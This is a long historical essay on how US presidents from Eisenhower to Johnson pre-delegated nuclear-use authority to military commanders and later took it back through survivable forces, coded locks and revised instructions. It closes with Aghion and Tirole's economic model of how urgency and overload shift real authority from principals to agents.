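The other two were a nuclear attack on the United States, and a major assault on major American forces at sea or on foreign territory. In both cases, a commander had to make every effort to contact the president. If that failed, he was authorised to respond to a nuclear attack on the United States with a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. If the assault was on forces abroad, he could strike the hostile forces but not the Soviet Union itself.

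Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use weapons that would hit only military forces was "a very much less serious matter" than one that would cause enormous civilian damage. Timing also favored this distinction, because an interceptor is useless if it fires after a bomber has dropped its bomb, while retaliation can wait for an order as long as enough weapons survive. The consequences of a mistake also differed greatly. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, cites a June 1961 estimate by the Joint Chiefs that the new national war plan would kill about 80 million people in the Soviet Union if only the forces on alert attacked, and about 108 million if the full force did. He considers it unclear how the advance permissions fit with this plan.

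The air-defence permission was not necessarily safe. Nuclear air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961, and the historian Christopher Bright, whose research the Archive presented in 2010, thinks they may have been among the most dangerous weapons in it. They were spread widely across the country, and their commanders already had permission to fire. A mistaken interception would have done far less damage than a mistaken strike on Soviet cities, but it could have happened in many more places, and in a crisis other commanders might have taken the explosion for an enemy bomb.

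### Conventional attack in Europe

These rules could have allowed the United States to use nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower asked in December 1958 whether the instructions applied only if the enemy had already used them. Gray told him that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* authorises the European commander to defend his forces against attack by the Sino-Soviet Bloc, and the declassified passages do not require the attack to be nuclear. Burr concludes that the commander could have ordered a nuclear response if the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery.

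This was deliberate. Official policy treated nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal, and NATO planned to use them early in any large war in central Europe. Eisenhower had reservations about answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons, but he believed Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. If he was right, the threat would prevent the attack and no commander would need the permission.

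Such a case fits poorly, however, with the reason officials gave for delegating. An armoured invasion of West Germany would not have destroyed Washington, and the president might well have been within reach. The instructions still required urgency, but Bundy's summary shows how a commander under heavy attack could meet that condition. He had to make "every effort consistent with the preservation of his command" to reach the president, a requirement that applied only to assaults on forces abroad. If he believed that his army would be lost before an answer came, he could stop trying. The permission could therefore apply with the president alive and most communications working, as long as the commander thought the battle was moving too fast to wait.

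Striking only the hostile forces was meant to keep a war in Europe from turning automatically into an attack on the Soviet homeland. Whether this would have worked depended on Soviet leaders, who publicly rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

### Kennedy's silence and Johnson's denial

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, showed Kennedy a book containing the advance authorisations. Bundy warned Kennedy that same month that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions as they were because, Burr explains, he did not want to overturn a major military decision by Eisenhower, who had commanded the D-Day landings. The delegation stayed in force unless a president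 revoked it, so Kennedy would have had to overrule Eisenhower openly to end it.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, came to share Bundy's worry. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide on a response. But in March 1964 he joined the Joint Chiefs in recommending the updated instructions to Johnson. The declassified papers do not explain why he changed his position, if he did.

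During the presidential election later that year, Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, spoke publicly about advance authority for commanders, and Johnson denied that any existed. On 22 September Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement, in case Eisenhower accused him of deception. In his summary of the four emergencies the next day, Bundy suggested that anything the White House said over the next few days might take account of the difference between defensive use and attacks on cities. This would have allowed a partial but truthful answer, but Johnson never corrected the record.

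Public evidence was enough to show that the denial was false, since Partridge had described the air-defence permission in a national magazine seven years earlier. The denial was much harder to disprove for retaliation and for Europe, because Eisenhower had let only a few commanders and officials know about those permissions. He had imposed this secrecy partly to prevent misuse, but it also kept voters from learning that the arrangement existed.

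### What remains secret

Scholars first mentioned the predelegations in print in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive began requesting the detailed instructions in 1993 and obtained them, with deletions, in April 2001. Burr reports that the Defense Department's representative on the declassification panel apparently objected to full release because some passages related to war plans still in effect.

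The instructions for individual commanders have the largest gaps. Censors withheld three consecutive pages of the Strategic Air Command instructions, four of the European ones and five of the Atlantic ones, along with most of the operational limits. Historians therefore know the general conditions for using nuclear weapons better than the exact wording a commander would have read in an emergency. The full list of people allowed to know about the instructions is also secret, as are most of the revised instructions Johnson approved in 1968. Richard Nixon inherited the system, and Burr could not establish whether Nixon changed it significantly. Studies by Bruce Blair, a former missile officer and scholar of nuclear command, indicate that some form of predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

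## Did predelegation weaken civilian control?

Eisenhower kept the right to decide when the United States would use nuclear weapons and could have cancelled the advance permissions at any time, so civilian control formally survived. Whether it survived in practice depends on how far down the ranks the authority went, what the next administration knew about it, who outside the government could check it, and which weapons and plans the armed forces came to rely on because they had it.

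### An elected president's decision

Eisenhower chose to grant the authority; no general took it for himself. He spent about three years editing the terms and kept the power to withdraw it. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that some people might consider the president's sole power to order nuclear use the maximum of civilian control. If so, a president who decides in advance is exercising that control, much as a minister does when signing a rule for officials to apply later.

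The terms of the authorisation support this reading. The Joint Chiefs called it "an emergency measure" in their instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, which the State Department has published in part. They also made him responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

The National Security Archive adds that presidents gave these permissions partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. For example, a general in West Germany who had lost contact with Washington would have had nuclear weapons nearby with or without the instructions, but the instructions barred him from attacking the Soviet Union unless the United States itself was under attack. Presidents thought a crisis over Berlin was among the most likely ways for a war to begin, so this limit applied to a case they particularly feared.

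Eisenhower also controlled these weapons closely in peacetime. At the June 1958 meeting where he reviewed the draft instructions, his advisers discussed a plan for the army to fire nuclear air-defence missiles at drone aircraft over the Gulf of Mexico, off the Florida coast. He said he would reconsider if Cuba or Mexico objected. A month later Dulles, who had consulted both governments, urged him to move the exercise to the Pacific. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower stopped it a week before it was due. He kept this control even though air-defence commanders already had his permission to use nuclear weapons against enemy bombers.

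The episode is good evidence that Eisenhower exercised control when he had a month to think, but much weaker evidence of how much control he would have had in a war, when commanders would apply his instructions without him.

### Peter Roman's question

Peter Roman, a political scientist, called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" and asked why civilian leaders had "willingly reduced their control on such a critical area" and accepted the greater danger. Burr, who quotes the question, thinks historians have yet to answer it fully. His question rests on the claim that civilians can lose control by giving it away, which defenders of predelegation have to answer. Eisenhower's consent didn't make the loss any smaller, because once the sealed instructions went out, several unelected officers could start a nuclear war without breaking an order.

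One reply is that predelegation took no control from the president in the worst case. If he was dead and no successor could get an order through, civilian control had already failed, and his written instructions were the nearest substitute. This is persuasive for a strike that destroyed Washington. It is less persuasive when the president is alive but communications are working badly, because he still has control, and a commander who decides he has waited long enough can take it from him.

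Burr's account suggests that Eisenhower accepted the risk because he expected deterrence to work and had great confidence that his commanders would not exceed the permission. But the instructions were addressed to posts, such as the head of Strategic Air Command, rather than to the particular officers he trusted in 1959. The instructions outlasted his presidency, so later presidents had to trust officers he had never assessed.

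### Ellsberg's account of the Pacific command

The most serious claim about loss of control came from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In 1959 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the air force. He joined a task force studying nuclear command for Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command. Felt let the team "talk to anyone, see anything", and over two years it visited every command post in the region.

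Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, recalls learning that Eisenhower had delegated authority to use nuclear weapons to commanders like Felt, for a crisis in which the president was unavailable or communications had failed, and that Felt had delegated it to his own subordinates on similar terms. Communications from Hawaii to both Washington and the western Pacific failed about once a day on average. An outage alone did not permit anyone to attack, but during a crisis it would have removed the main obstacle to one.

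Ellsberg had described a much more junior officer at a news conference during Jimmy Carter's presidency. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, recounts his claim that a major at Kunsan in South Korea had twelve aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. At Kadena, on Okinawa, Ellsberg watched an alert drill in which pilots raced by jeep to their single-seat fighter-bombers and ten planes started their engines almost together. The planes carried 1.1-megaton bombs and were ready to take off at ten minutes' notice.

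The declassified papers confirm part of this account by showing that Eisenhower delegated authority to his top commanders. Ellsberg had said so publicly about two decades before the first papers came out in 1998. He was right about a closely guarded secret, which is a reason to take the rest of the account seriously.

They don't confirm what he said about Felt. In 1998 the National Security Archive published instructions to individual commanders for Strategic Air Command, Europe and the Atlantic, but none for the Pacific. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported at the time that it was unclear how widely commanders had held the authority.

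The known rules would have allowed some of what Ellsberg describes. Under the 1957 authorisation, Felt could have passed his authority to the head of the Seventh Fleet, but by December 1958 Eisenhower wanted to approve any such step himself. The Green Party's *The Doomsday Machine Summary* includes a passage, apparently from Ellsberg's later book, in which commanders subdelegate with the president's authorisation. Eisenhower may have approved subdelegation in the Pacific even though he resisted it in Europe, but no known record shows that he did. If he didn't, either Felt went further than the president wanted or Ellsberg misunderstood what people told him.

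The story about the major is weaker still as evidence of subdelegation, because it concerns what he felt he could do. He may have had no written permission and have concluded on his own that he would act if war came and nobody answered. That would still be a problem for civilian control, since a man with twelve hydrogen bombs who believes he may use them is dangerous even if he is wrong about the rules. But the story is evidence only of his beliefs and the readiness of his aircraft, and does not show that Eisenhower's permission reached his rank.

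Other writers have repeated Ellsberg's account without independently confirming it, including a reviewer for the Arms Control Association who relates his findings of "widespread predelegation". Felt's subdelegation is plausible, and Ellsberg was well placed to hear of it, but the claim still depends on his account.

### Bundy's warning to Kennedy

McGeorge Bundy's memorandum to President Kennedy of 30 January 1961, ten days after the inauguration, looks at first like independent support. The State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination* gives its subject as "Policies previously approved in NSC which need review". The National Security Archive quotes Bundy's concern that "decisions-in-advance" might let a subordinate commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" start a thermonuclear war if he could not reach the president.

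Bundy wrote of a military action without specifying that it was nuclear. He seems to have understood at once that the permission could apply to a conventional attack, which historians concluded forty years later from the declassified text.

Ellsberg, however, says that he briefed Bundy alone that same month about the delegation to theatre commanders, Felt's subdelegation and the daily failures of communication. He remembers Bundy taking particular interest in the ways a war might start without the president's order. Bundy may therefore have been repeating what Ellsberg told him, though he could have had another source, since Eisenhower's staff secretary had shown Kennedy the authorisations before the inauguration. In any case, the warning is not confirmation that Felt passed his authority down, because "subordinate commander" could equally mean Felt himself.

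The evidence is stronger on what the new administration knew. Within days of Kennedy taking office, his adviser told him plainly that an officer might start a nuclear war without him. Kennedy had the legal power to revoke the instructions but left them in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Kennedy knew the risk of predelegation and accepted it, which one could call civilian control. But he never had to make the decision afresh, because Eisenhower's authorization stayed in force if he did nothing. If it had expired with Eisenhower's term, Kennedy would have needed a reason to renew it.

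### What Congress and the public could check

The government advertised its nuclear air-defence weapons while concealing the permission to fire them. In December 1956, the month the rules for using that permission took effect, Herbert Loper, an aide to the secretary of defence, argued for a public announcement that the weapons were effective and that the military could deploy them safely. He wrote that "public knowledge and understanding" was a "matter of major importance" because the weapons would stand close to so many people. The air-defence command's publicity officer arranged for five air force officers, all volunteers, to stand in the Nevada desert the following July while a Genie rocket exploded 18,000 feet above them.

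Less than two months later, General Partridge revealed in *U.S. News & World Report* that his command could fire without asking the president. According to the National Security Archive, Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, asked for an explanation after the *New York Times* picked this up in October 1958. He learned that Partridge's command had also used the interview to brief other journalists. About a month earlier, the command had received a message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject, but Partridge had disregarded it because the wording left him unsure that it applied to his command. Quarles told Eisenhower that Partridge was contrite and that he sympathised with the general's confusion.

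The matter concerned only publicity, and Partridge may well have been honestly confused. But his command held the only advance permission then in force, and when he received a restriction he found ambiguous, he carried on as before. Eisenhower feared that commanders would read the instructions he was then editing in the same way, and a wrong guess about those could have started a nuclear war.

After Partridge's magazine interview, anyone, including members of Congress, could know that the air-defence permission existed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme for Congress, already took a close interest in nuclear air-defence weapons, and in 1956 it had asked the Atomic Energy Commission to consider testing complete Genie and Nike Hercules missiles. But nobody could have learned from the interview about the later permissions for retaliation or for war in Europe.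 The full list of people who knew about those permissions remains secret, so it is uncertain whether any member of Congress did.

Publicity did not automatically lead to scrutiny. The historian Christopher Bright found little public dissent over nuclear air defence, even within the young anti-nuclear movement. By 1964, when President Johnson issued his denial, voters could have used the facts, but they had no document to check his statement against. When Ellsberg contradicted the official story over a decade later, the public still had only his word as evidence.

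### Nike Hercules in the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, a senior commander asked whether he could still rely on his advance authority. The answer showed a loss of control that does not appear in the instructions.

American planners had not prepared for a bomber attack from the south, so Florida had no anti-aircraft missiles when Soviet Il-28 bombers appeared in Cuba. On 24 October General John Gerhart, head of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, ordered a mobile battalion of Nike Hercules missiles sent by train from Fort Bliss in Texas to the Miami area.

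The rules for Florida allowed only conventional weapons. Gerhart objected in a cable to the Joint Chiefs on 26 October, arguing that if Soviet bombers came from Cuba, it was "imperative to use weapons with maximum kill capability". He reminded them that he already had advance authority to use nuclear weapons in certain cases, and asked whether the Atlantic commander's war plan changed that authority if a raid crossed the American border or the air-defence zone around it. He also pointed out that in most places his Nike Hercules units had no conventional warheads.

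The Joint Chiefs replied that air defence around Florida was to be non-nuclear, except that Gerhart's forces could use nuclear weapons against hostile aircraft if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. A raid from Cuba alone did not justify a nuclear response, but one that seemed to be part of a wider Soviet attack did, so somebody would have had to tell the two apart while the bombers were on their way.

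Lieutenant General Theodore Parker, the army's deputy chief of staff, was on duty in the Joint Chiefs' war room and asked his subordinates whether it was "a fact" that Nike Hercules sites around the country had so few conventional warheads. According to the war room's journal for 31 October, the reply was "For the most part this is true." Each of 34 sites had two high-explosive warheads. The battalion on its way to Florida was an exception, with conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles.

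The system worked well in one respect. Gerhart asked before acting, and the Joint Chiefs overrode a standing permission in one region within days. But they could enforce a non-nuclear rule in Florida only because the battalion there had conventional warheads, more than the 68 held by all 34 sites in the journal combined. If President Kennedy had wanted the same rule for the whole country, most Nike Hercules crews would have had to use a nuclear warhead or hold their fire.

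Bright concludes that top defence officials wanted a conventional response but did not realise how far plans and deployments relied on nuclear weapons alone. If a general in the war room had to ask, the president probably did not know either.

Advance permission was part of the reason so many air-defence sites had only nuclear warheads. The Killian panel had recommended the warheads and advance authority together, since the warheads would be of little use if crews had to wait for the president's answer. Once the authority was in place, the services could rely on nuclear warheads and had less reason to stock any other kind. Officials also valued nuclear warheads for their large blast, and might have bought many of them even without predelegation. But it would then have been reckless to leave so many sites with no other warheads.

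The war plan restricted choices too. The instructions to Strategic Air Command allowed its head to retaliate only against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". But Ellsberg describes a plan with essentially one target list, however a war started. It included 151 "urban-industrial targets" and would have struck Chinese cities even if China had taken no part. If he is right, a commander cut off after a purely Soviet attack had permission to retaliate only against the Soviet Union, but his prepared plan would have destroyed China as well. Predelegation didn't create this problem, because a president giving the order in person would have faced the same rigid plan. But a president could have asked for something else, while an isolated commander would probably have used the plan he had.

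### Legal authority, practical control and outside scrutiny

Presidents lost almost no legal authority through predelegation. They could revoke or revise the instructions, though they were slow to revise them. Johnson did so after his civilian and military advisers interrupted intense meetings on Vietnam to recommend changes on 14 October 1968, according to the National Security Archive. By then the instructions were almost nine years old, and Johnson had only three months left in office.

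The loss of practical control was greater, though nobody can measure it exactly. Much of it came from unreliable communications, aircraft standing ready to take off and missile sites without conventional warheads, rather than from the text Eisenhower had carefully edited. It was also harder to reverse, because replacing a missile site's warheads took more than the letter needed to cancel a permission. If Kennedy had withdrawn the air-defence permission at the height of the Cuban crisis, he would have regained authority over the Nike Hercules force, but it would have lost most of its ability to shoot down bombers.

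Predelegation weakened outside scrutiny most. Apart from what Partridge let slip, the public had no official evidence of the permissions for about four decades, and when the first documents appeared in 1998, the Clinton White House would not discuss them. This secrecy made the loss of practical control harder to notice. The officials who knew about the permissions had little reason to ask what the crews would fire without them, and a congressional committee that might have asked could not, because it had never seen the instructions.

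## Was the time pressure real, and how did presidents take authority back?

American officials could not slow down a ballistic missile, but some of the time pressure came from arrangements that presidents could change. The government had left the president and nearly all his legal successors in Washington, dependent on unprotected telephone lines, with a war plan that worked only if someone launched it at once. Much of the authority that presidents recovered after 1960 came from changing these arrangements.

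### From hours to minutes

A bomber flying at 500 miles an hour takes ten hours to cover 5,000 miles. According to Wainstein and colleagues, the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across northern Canada and the sea approaches, could give several hours' notice of a bomber attack. An intercontinental missile covers a similar distance in about half an hour. The air force began operating its first missile-warning radar, in Greenland, in September 1960, and planners expected it to give 15 to 25 minutes' warning.

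The president would have had less time. A Pentagon study of that month estimated he could count on between zero and about 15 minutes before the first warheads landed. The higher figure assumed that every part of the system worked perfectly and that the Soviet Union used neither sabotage nor missiles from submarines. He would also have had to ask whether the attack was real. On 5 October 1960 the Greenland radar picked up echoes from the moon, which the system registered as a possible missile threat. Officers treated the alarm as false, partly because the system had predicted no points of impact.

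Eisenhower signed his first two authorisations, in April 1956 and May 1957, before the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile. Planners at the time designed the government's emergency shelters assuming at least three hours' warning. The actual warning might have been much shorter in 1957, but that would have been because the United States had not yet finished building its early-warning radars.

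Only air-defence crews faced a time limit that earlier warning could not remove. The danger for retaliation was that the president might be dead or unreachable, or that the bombers might be destroyed on the ground before he gave the order.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Many Americans also believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in numbers, first of bombers and then of missiles. A National Intelligence Estimate of August 1956 projected about 800 Soviet heavy bombers by the middle of 1960, but the actual number was below 200. In August 1958 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962, or even by 1961. In September 1961 they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers.

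The Killian panel had argued for the air-defence permission because there was little time between detecting a bomber and having to shoot it down, and that time is the same for ten bombers as for 800. The high bomber estimates of the same period may also have influenced the permission, but they more plausibly affected how many nuclear air-defence weapons the United States built, and so how many crews it covered. In 1961 McNamara found that the computer network for directing air defence was designed for raids by hundreds of bombers, a threat he told President Kennedy had "failed to materialize".

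The missile gap cannot explain the authorisation of May 1957, because Eisenhower signed it months before the first Soviet satellite set off the alarm about missiles. In 1958 and 1959, when that alarm was near its height, he was narrowing the draft instructions. President Johnson renewed the permissions in 1964, after the gap had ended.

An attack on the leadership would also have needed few missiles. According to the Pentagon study of September 1960, some 35 missiles of the kind expected by the mid-1960s would have a better than 90 per cent chance of destroying all 14 headquarters in the nuclear chain of command. Fifteen would be enough to destroy the few centres that served the president and the Joint Chiefs, if half the missiles landed within a mile of their targets. Even the reduced estimate of 1961 was therefore close to the number needed, though early Soviet missiles may have been too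 inaccurate. The inflated estimates probably made delegation easier to accept, but the case for it didn't depend on them.

### Why the minutes mattered so much

In February 1961 McNamara told Kennedy that the chain of command was "highly vulnerable in almost every link". Losing a dozen sites or fewer could cut the forces off from all high-level direction. The emergency centres outside Washington were not staffed around the clock, and reaching them by helicopter took about 30 minutes, longer than the expected warning of a missile attack.

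The war plan made matters worse. It called for one enormous strike, which nobody could stop after an authentic order was given. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to Kennedy's military representative, General Maxwell Taylor, pointed out that the plan also assumed at least an hour's warning, enough time for the United States to ready nearly 900 bombers and missiles with almost 1,500 weapons. That assumption was outdated, because the missile radars could not reliably give even half an hour's warning.

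The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to solve the problem by delegating more. In October 1960 they proposed that if neither the president nor the vice president was available, the decision should pass to the secretary of defence or his deputy, and then to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs or the senior service chief. They also wanted an "explicit retaliatory doctrine", under which subordinates would carry out an agreed response once an attack crossed an agreed threshold. In 1961 a task force under General Earle Partridge, who had revealed the air-defence permission in 1957 and since retired, went further. It proposed an Emergency Representative of the President, who would take over the president's war powers if neither the president nor a successor was available.

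Opposition in the Pentagon and the White House stopped Partridge's plan, and Wainstein and colleagues found no sign that a president had approved the doctrine. They also doubted that delegation would have solved the problem. The general given the authority might be no more likely to survive than the president. If he did survive, he might be unable to tell whether the country's leaders were dead or out of contact.

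Their 1975 study for the Defense Department shows how well Eisenhower had kept his secret. They remarked that if a president had quietly told commanders what to do, "it was one of the best-kept secrets in government". Eisenhower had done so. In *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, Burr (2012) says the subject was so sensitive that even the writers of top secret studies of command could not discuss it freely. As a result, official studies of whether to delegate left out, for years, the delegation that already existed.

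### Forces that could wait for an order

The Kennedy administration tried to reduce the need for a quick decision. It moved rapidly to build missile forces that could survive a first strike, including the missile submarines that the navy had developed at the end of the 1950s. Within a few years McNamara was claiming that these forces could survive any attack within the enemy's power and still destroy Soviet cities "in a controlled and deliberate way". If weapons will still be there tomorrow, a commander who can't reach the president tonight can wait for orders from a successor. Survivable forces thus served part of the purpose of predelegation, since they kept retaliation likely without letting a general order it.

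Command was harder to protect than missiles. In February 1962 McNamara approved a system with four command centres: one in the Pentagon, an underground backup in Maryland, a cruiser in coastal waters and an aircraft near Washington. The air force thought the aircraft could carry the president out of the area within 15 minutes. A separate system for the bomber force put commanders in the air so that someone could still pass on an order after an attack.

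Kennedy also shortened the path from his own decision to a launch. Early in 1962, according to Burr, he asked what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to start a strike at once, "without prior staffing at the Pentagon". By November the White House had a folder of emergency procedures for the satchel that a military aide carried for the president, later known as the football. The shorter path weakened the argument that commanders had no time to consult him. But it removed staff from the process, so it strengthened the president's control without requiring a second person to approve a launch.

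Succession received less attention. A committee reported in mid-1962 that the best solution was to always keep at least one of the president's legal successors at a protected, mobile or remote site. Wainstein and colleagues could find no decision on the proposal, and concluded that by 1972 the United States still had no assurance that presidential authority would survive a surprise attack. Presidents had therefore made the consequences of delay less severe, but they began to take back authority without having solved the problem that had led Eisenhower to delegate it.

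### Coded locks and the directive of June 1962

Better forces gave commanders less reason to act alone, but did not prevent it. To prevent it, Kennedy turned to coded locks called permissive action links. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* records a presidential directive of 6 April 1961 on securing nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorised use. According to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*, Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

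*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, which Kennedy issued on 6 June 1962, ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. Kennedy chose the widest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. That option covered weapons in Britain and those for attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. The narrowest would have covered only Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert.

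Wiesner described two kinds of lock. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would have an internal electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until it received a preset number. Some older bombs could not easily take this device, so they would have a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. The plugs for these bombs, and for nuclear shells and short-range missiles such as the Nike Hercules, would go into safes that destroyed their contents if forced open.

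Wiesner ranked the possible purposes of a lock from easiest to hardest. The easiest was stopping one mentally disturbed person, which existing measures already did in part. The next was meeting the legal and political requirements for American control, followed by preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle. The hardest was making a weapon useless to a group or government that had seized it, which would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He thought the available equipment would probably give decisive protection against the disturbed individual, but claimed only that it would "deter" unauthorised use by troops.

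The practical effect of predelegation depended on who held the code. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian beside the weapon, and that if the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready for use as before. A general with both the code and advance permission could fire without asking anyone. To end the permission in practice, a president therefore had to cancel the letter granting it and also keep the code from the general, but the directive did not say where the codes should be.

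The directive also left some weapons out. Wiesner had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front, where a junior officer could most easily feel compelled to use it. The directive also did not cover the air-defence missiles in the United States, whose commanders had held advance permission since 1956. The Minuteman missiles later had a separate system that required coded signals from higher headquarters before launch.

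Many officers disliked the new controls. Wainstein and colleagues describe years of disputes between the White House and McNamara's office on one side and, on the other, the Joint Chiefs and field commanders, who worried that safeguards would make weapons slower or less reliable. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints National Security Archive material, quotes an official named Pender on a memorandum in which the Joint Chiefs saw no need for change. The memorandum gave him the impression that units in the field would use their weapons "when and how they see fit", without waiting for the president. Wiesner answered the complaint about reliability by saying that the devices were simple. He argued that getting the unlocking number to the troops was a communication problem, and that any control system already had to be able to send an order to fire.

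The programme still needed pressure from above. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) gave it the highest national priority.

### The Furtherance revision of October 1968

The written permissions, code-named Furtherance by 1964, changed more slowly than the weapons. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) records what Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told Johnson about them on 14 October 1968. If the president had been killed or could not be found, the orders still called for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" after any attack on the United States, even a small or accidental one.

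Clifford recommended three changes. The response could be limited, and could target either country but not both. The response to a conventional attack would be conventional, not nuclear as the existing plan required. Commanders would receive two documents instead of one; Burr says the second summarised American agreements with other countries on nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, called the revision essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

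Clifford's description is hard to reconcile with the earlier papers. Eisenhower's instructions allowed retaliation only against the enemy responsible for the attack, and according to Bundy's 1964 summary, a commander could not strike the Soviet Union merely because its forces had attacked American troops abroad. Burr suspects that the 1964 instructions lacked an explicit provision for sparing China, and is unsure which plan required a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Clifford may also have simplified. He first refers to "authority to release" weapons but then says that a full response "was ordered", so it is unclear how much choice a commander had. Censors have removed too much of the 1964 text for historians to settle the matter.

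If Clifford was right, an isolated general had fewer choices than the president. The war plan that followed Kennedy's guidance of 1962 let a president exclude any country from an attack, but the emergency instructions still didn't reflect this in 1968. The Joint Chiefs supported the change when Clifford proposed it, so military opposition doesn't explain the delay, at least by then. Officials had exchanged papers on the instructions between 1965 and 1967, and Burr cannot say why the decision took so long. Survivable forces had made a slower and smaller response possible, but a civilian still had to review the old orders and question them.

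Johnson asked to see the detailed instructions the Joint Chiefs would write, so the White House could check how the military carried out his decision. The instructions show he had narrowed the delegation without ending it. They arranged for the "personal authority" of the heads of air defence, Strategic Air Command, Pacific Command and European Command to pass to someone else if a commander was unavailable. They also reminded commanders that the air-defence permission of 1956 was still in force.

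### Predelegation after 1968

The public record becomes very thin after Johnson. His staff apparently passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's incoming national security adviser, but little is public about what happened next, apart from Blair's evidence that some predelegation lasted into the late 1980s. Later presidents strengthened the alternative, which was to keep a lawful successor alive and in command. Jimmy Carter gave his vice president a separate nuclear football, as his successors also did, and the government drew up elaborate succession plans under Carter and Ronald Reagan. In 2012 Burr wrote that the public still could not know whether these plans had replaced predelegation.

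Official statements since then do not settle the question. Knight-Boyle quotes a November 2024 Defense Department report to Congress, which reaffirms that the president "remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". But the 1948 rule also reserved the decision to the president, and Eisenhower signed his advance permissions while it was in force.

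## Why do urgency and volume move authority to one actor?

When a decision is urgent, waiting for approval can do harm, which is why Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Volume was part of the Defense Department's case for taking custody of the weapons. With enough cases, nobody can review each one separately, even if all of them could safely wait for months. Under either pressure, an approver can keep the right to decide but have little influence over the outcome.

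### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They wanted to explain why superiors so often approve their subordinates' proposals when they are free to reject them.

In their model a principal, such as a chief executive, has formal authority over an agent, such as a division manager. The agent looks into several possible projects and proposes one. The principal can look into them too, but either may fail to find out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she chooses the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposed. If she doesn't, the agent has real authority, because she accepts his proposal, which she expects to gain something from, rather than guess and risk doing much worse.

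If the principal becomes informed with probability p and the agent with probability q, the agent effectively decides with probability q(1 − p). Suppose the agent is usually well informed, so q is 0.9. If the principal has enough time to reach p = 0.8, the agent decides 18 per cent of the time. If she gets busier and p falls to 0.2, the agent decides 72 per cent of the time under the same rules.

Overload lowers p because the principal's attention is limited. The more agents she supervises, the harder extra checking becomes, so she checks each one less. A manager who expects his boss to overrule him less often has more reason to study his projects, and once he is better informed, she gains less by checking him. Aghion and Tirole consider this added initiative an advantage, and they find that the best size for an organisation always leaves the principal somewhat overloaded. This conclusion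 suits a company looking for profitable projects better than a body whose job is to prevent a disaster.

In the model of urgency, a product will become obsolete after a certain time. The principal can start investigating only when she receives the proposal, and the product earns nothing until she approves it. The less time the product has left, the less she can gain by finding something better, so she investigates more briefly.

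An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the agent's project is worth on average three-quarters as much to the principal as the best one. An investigation to find the best one takes three weeks on average, with the same chance of finishing in any week. Each further week of investigation loses her three-quarters of a week's full profit, but gives her a one-in-three chance of gaining the other quarter for the rest of the product's life. Ignoring interest, the expected gain equals the loss when nine weeks of that life remain. She would therefore spend up to 17 weeks investigating if the product had a life of 26 weeks, but no more than three if it had a life of 12. If the product had a life of nine weeks or less, she would approve the agent's project without investigating.

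The agent may be able to create the urgency himself. Aghion and Tirole point out that if he submits a proposal late, he loses some of its value but also lowers the risk that the principal will overrule him. An agent whose project the principal would like has no reason to delay, so she might take lateness as a warning and investigate more closely. They did not work this case out formally, but they did show that an agent whose aims differ enough from the principal's does better to withhold information that would make her investigation easier. An overloaded approver therefore can't count on applicants to speed up the review.

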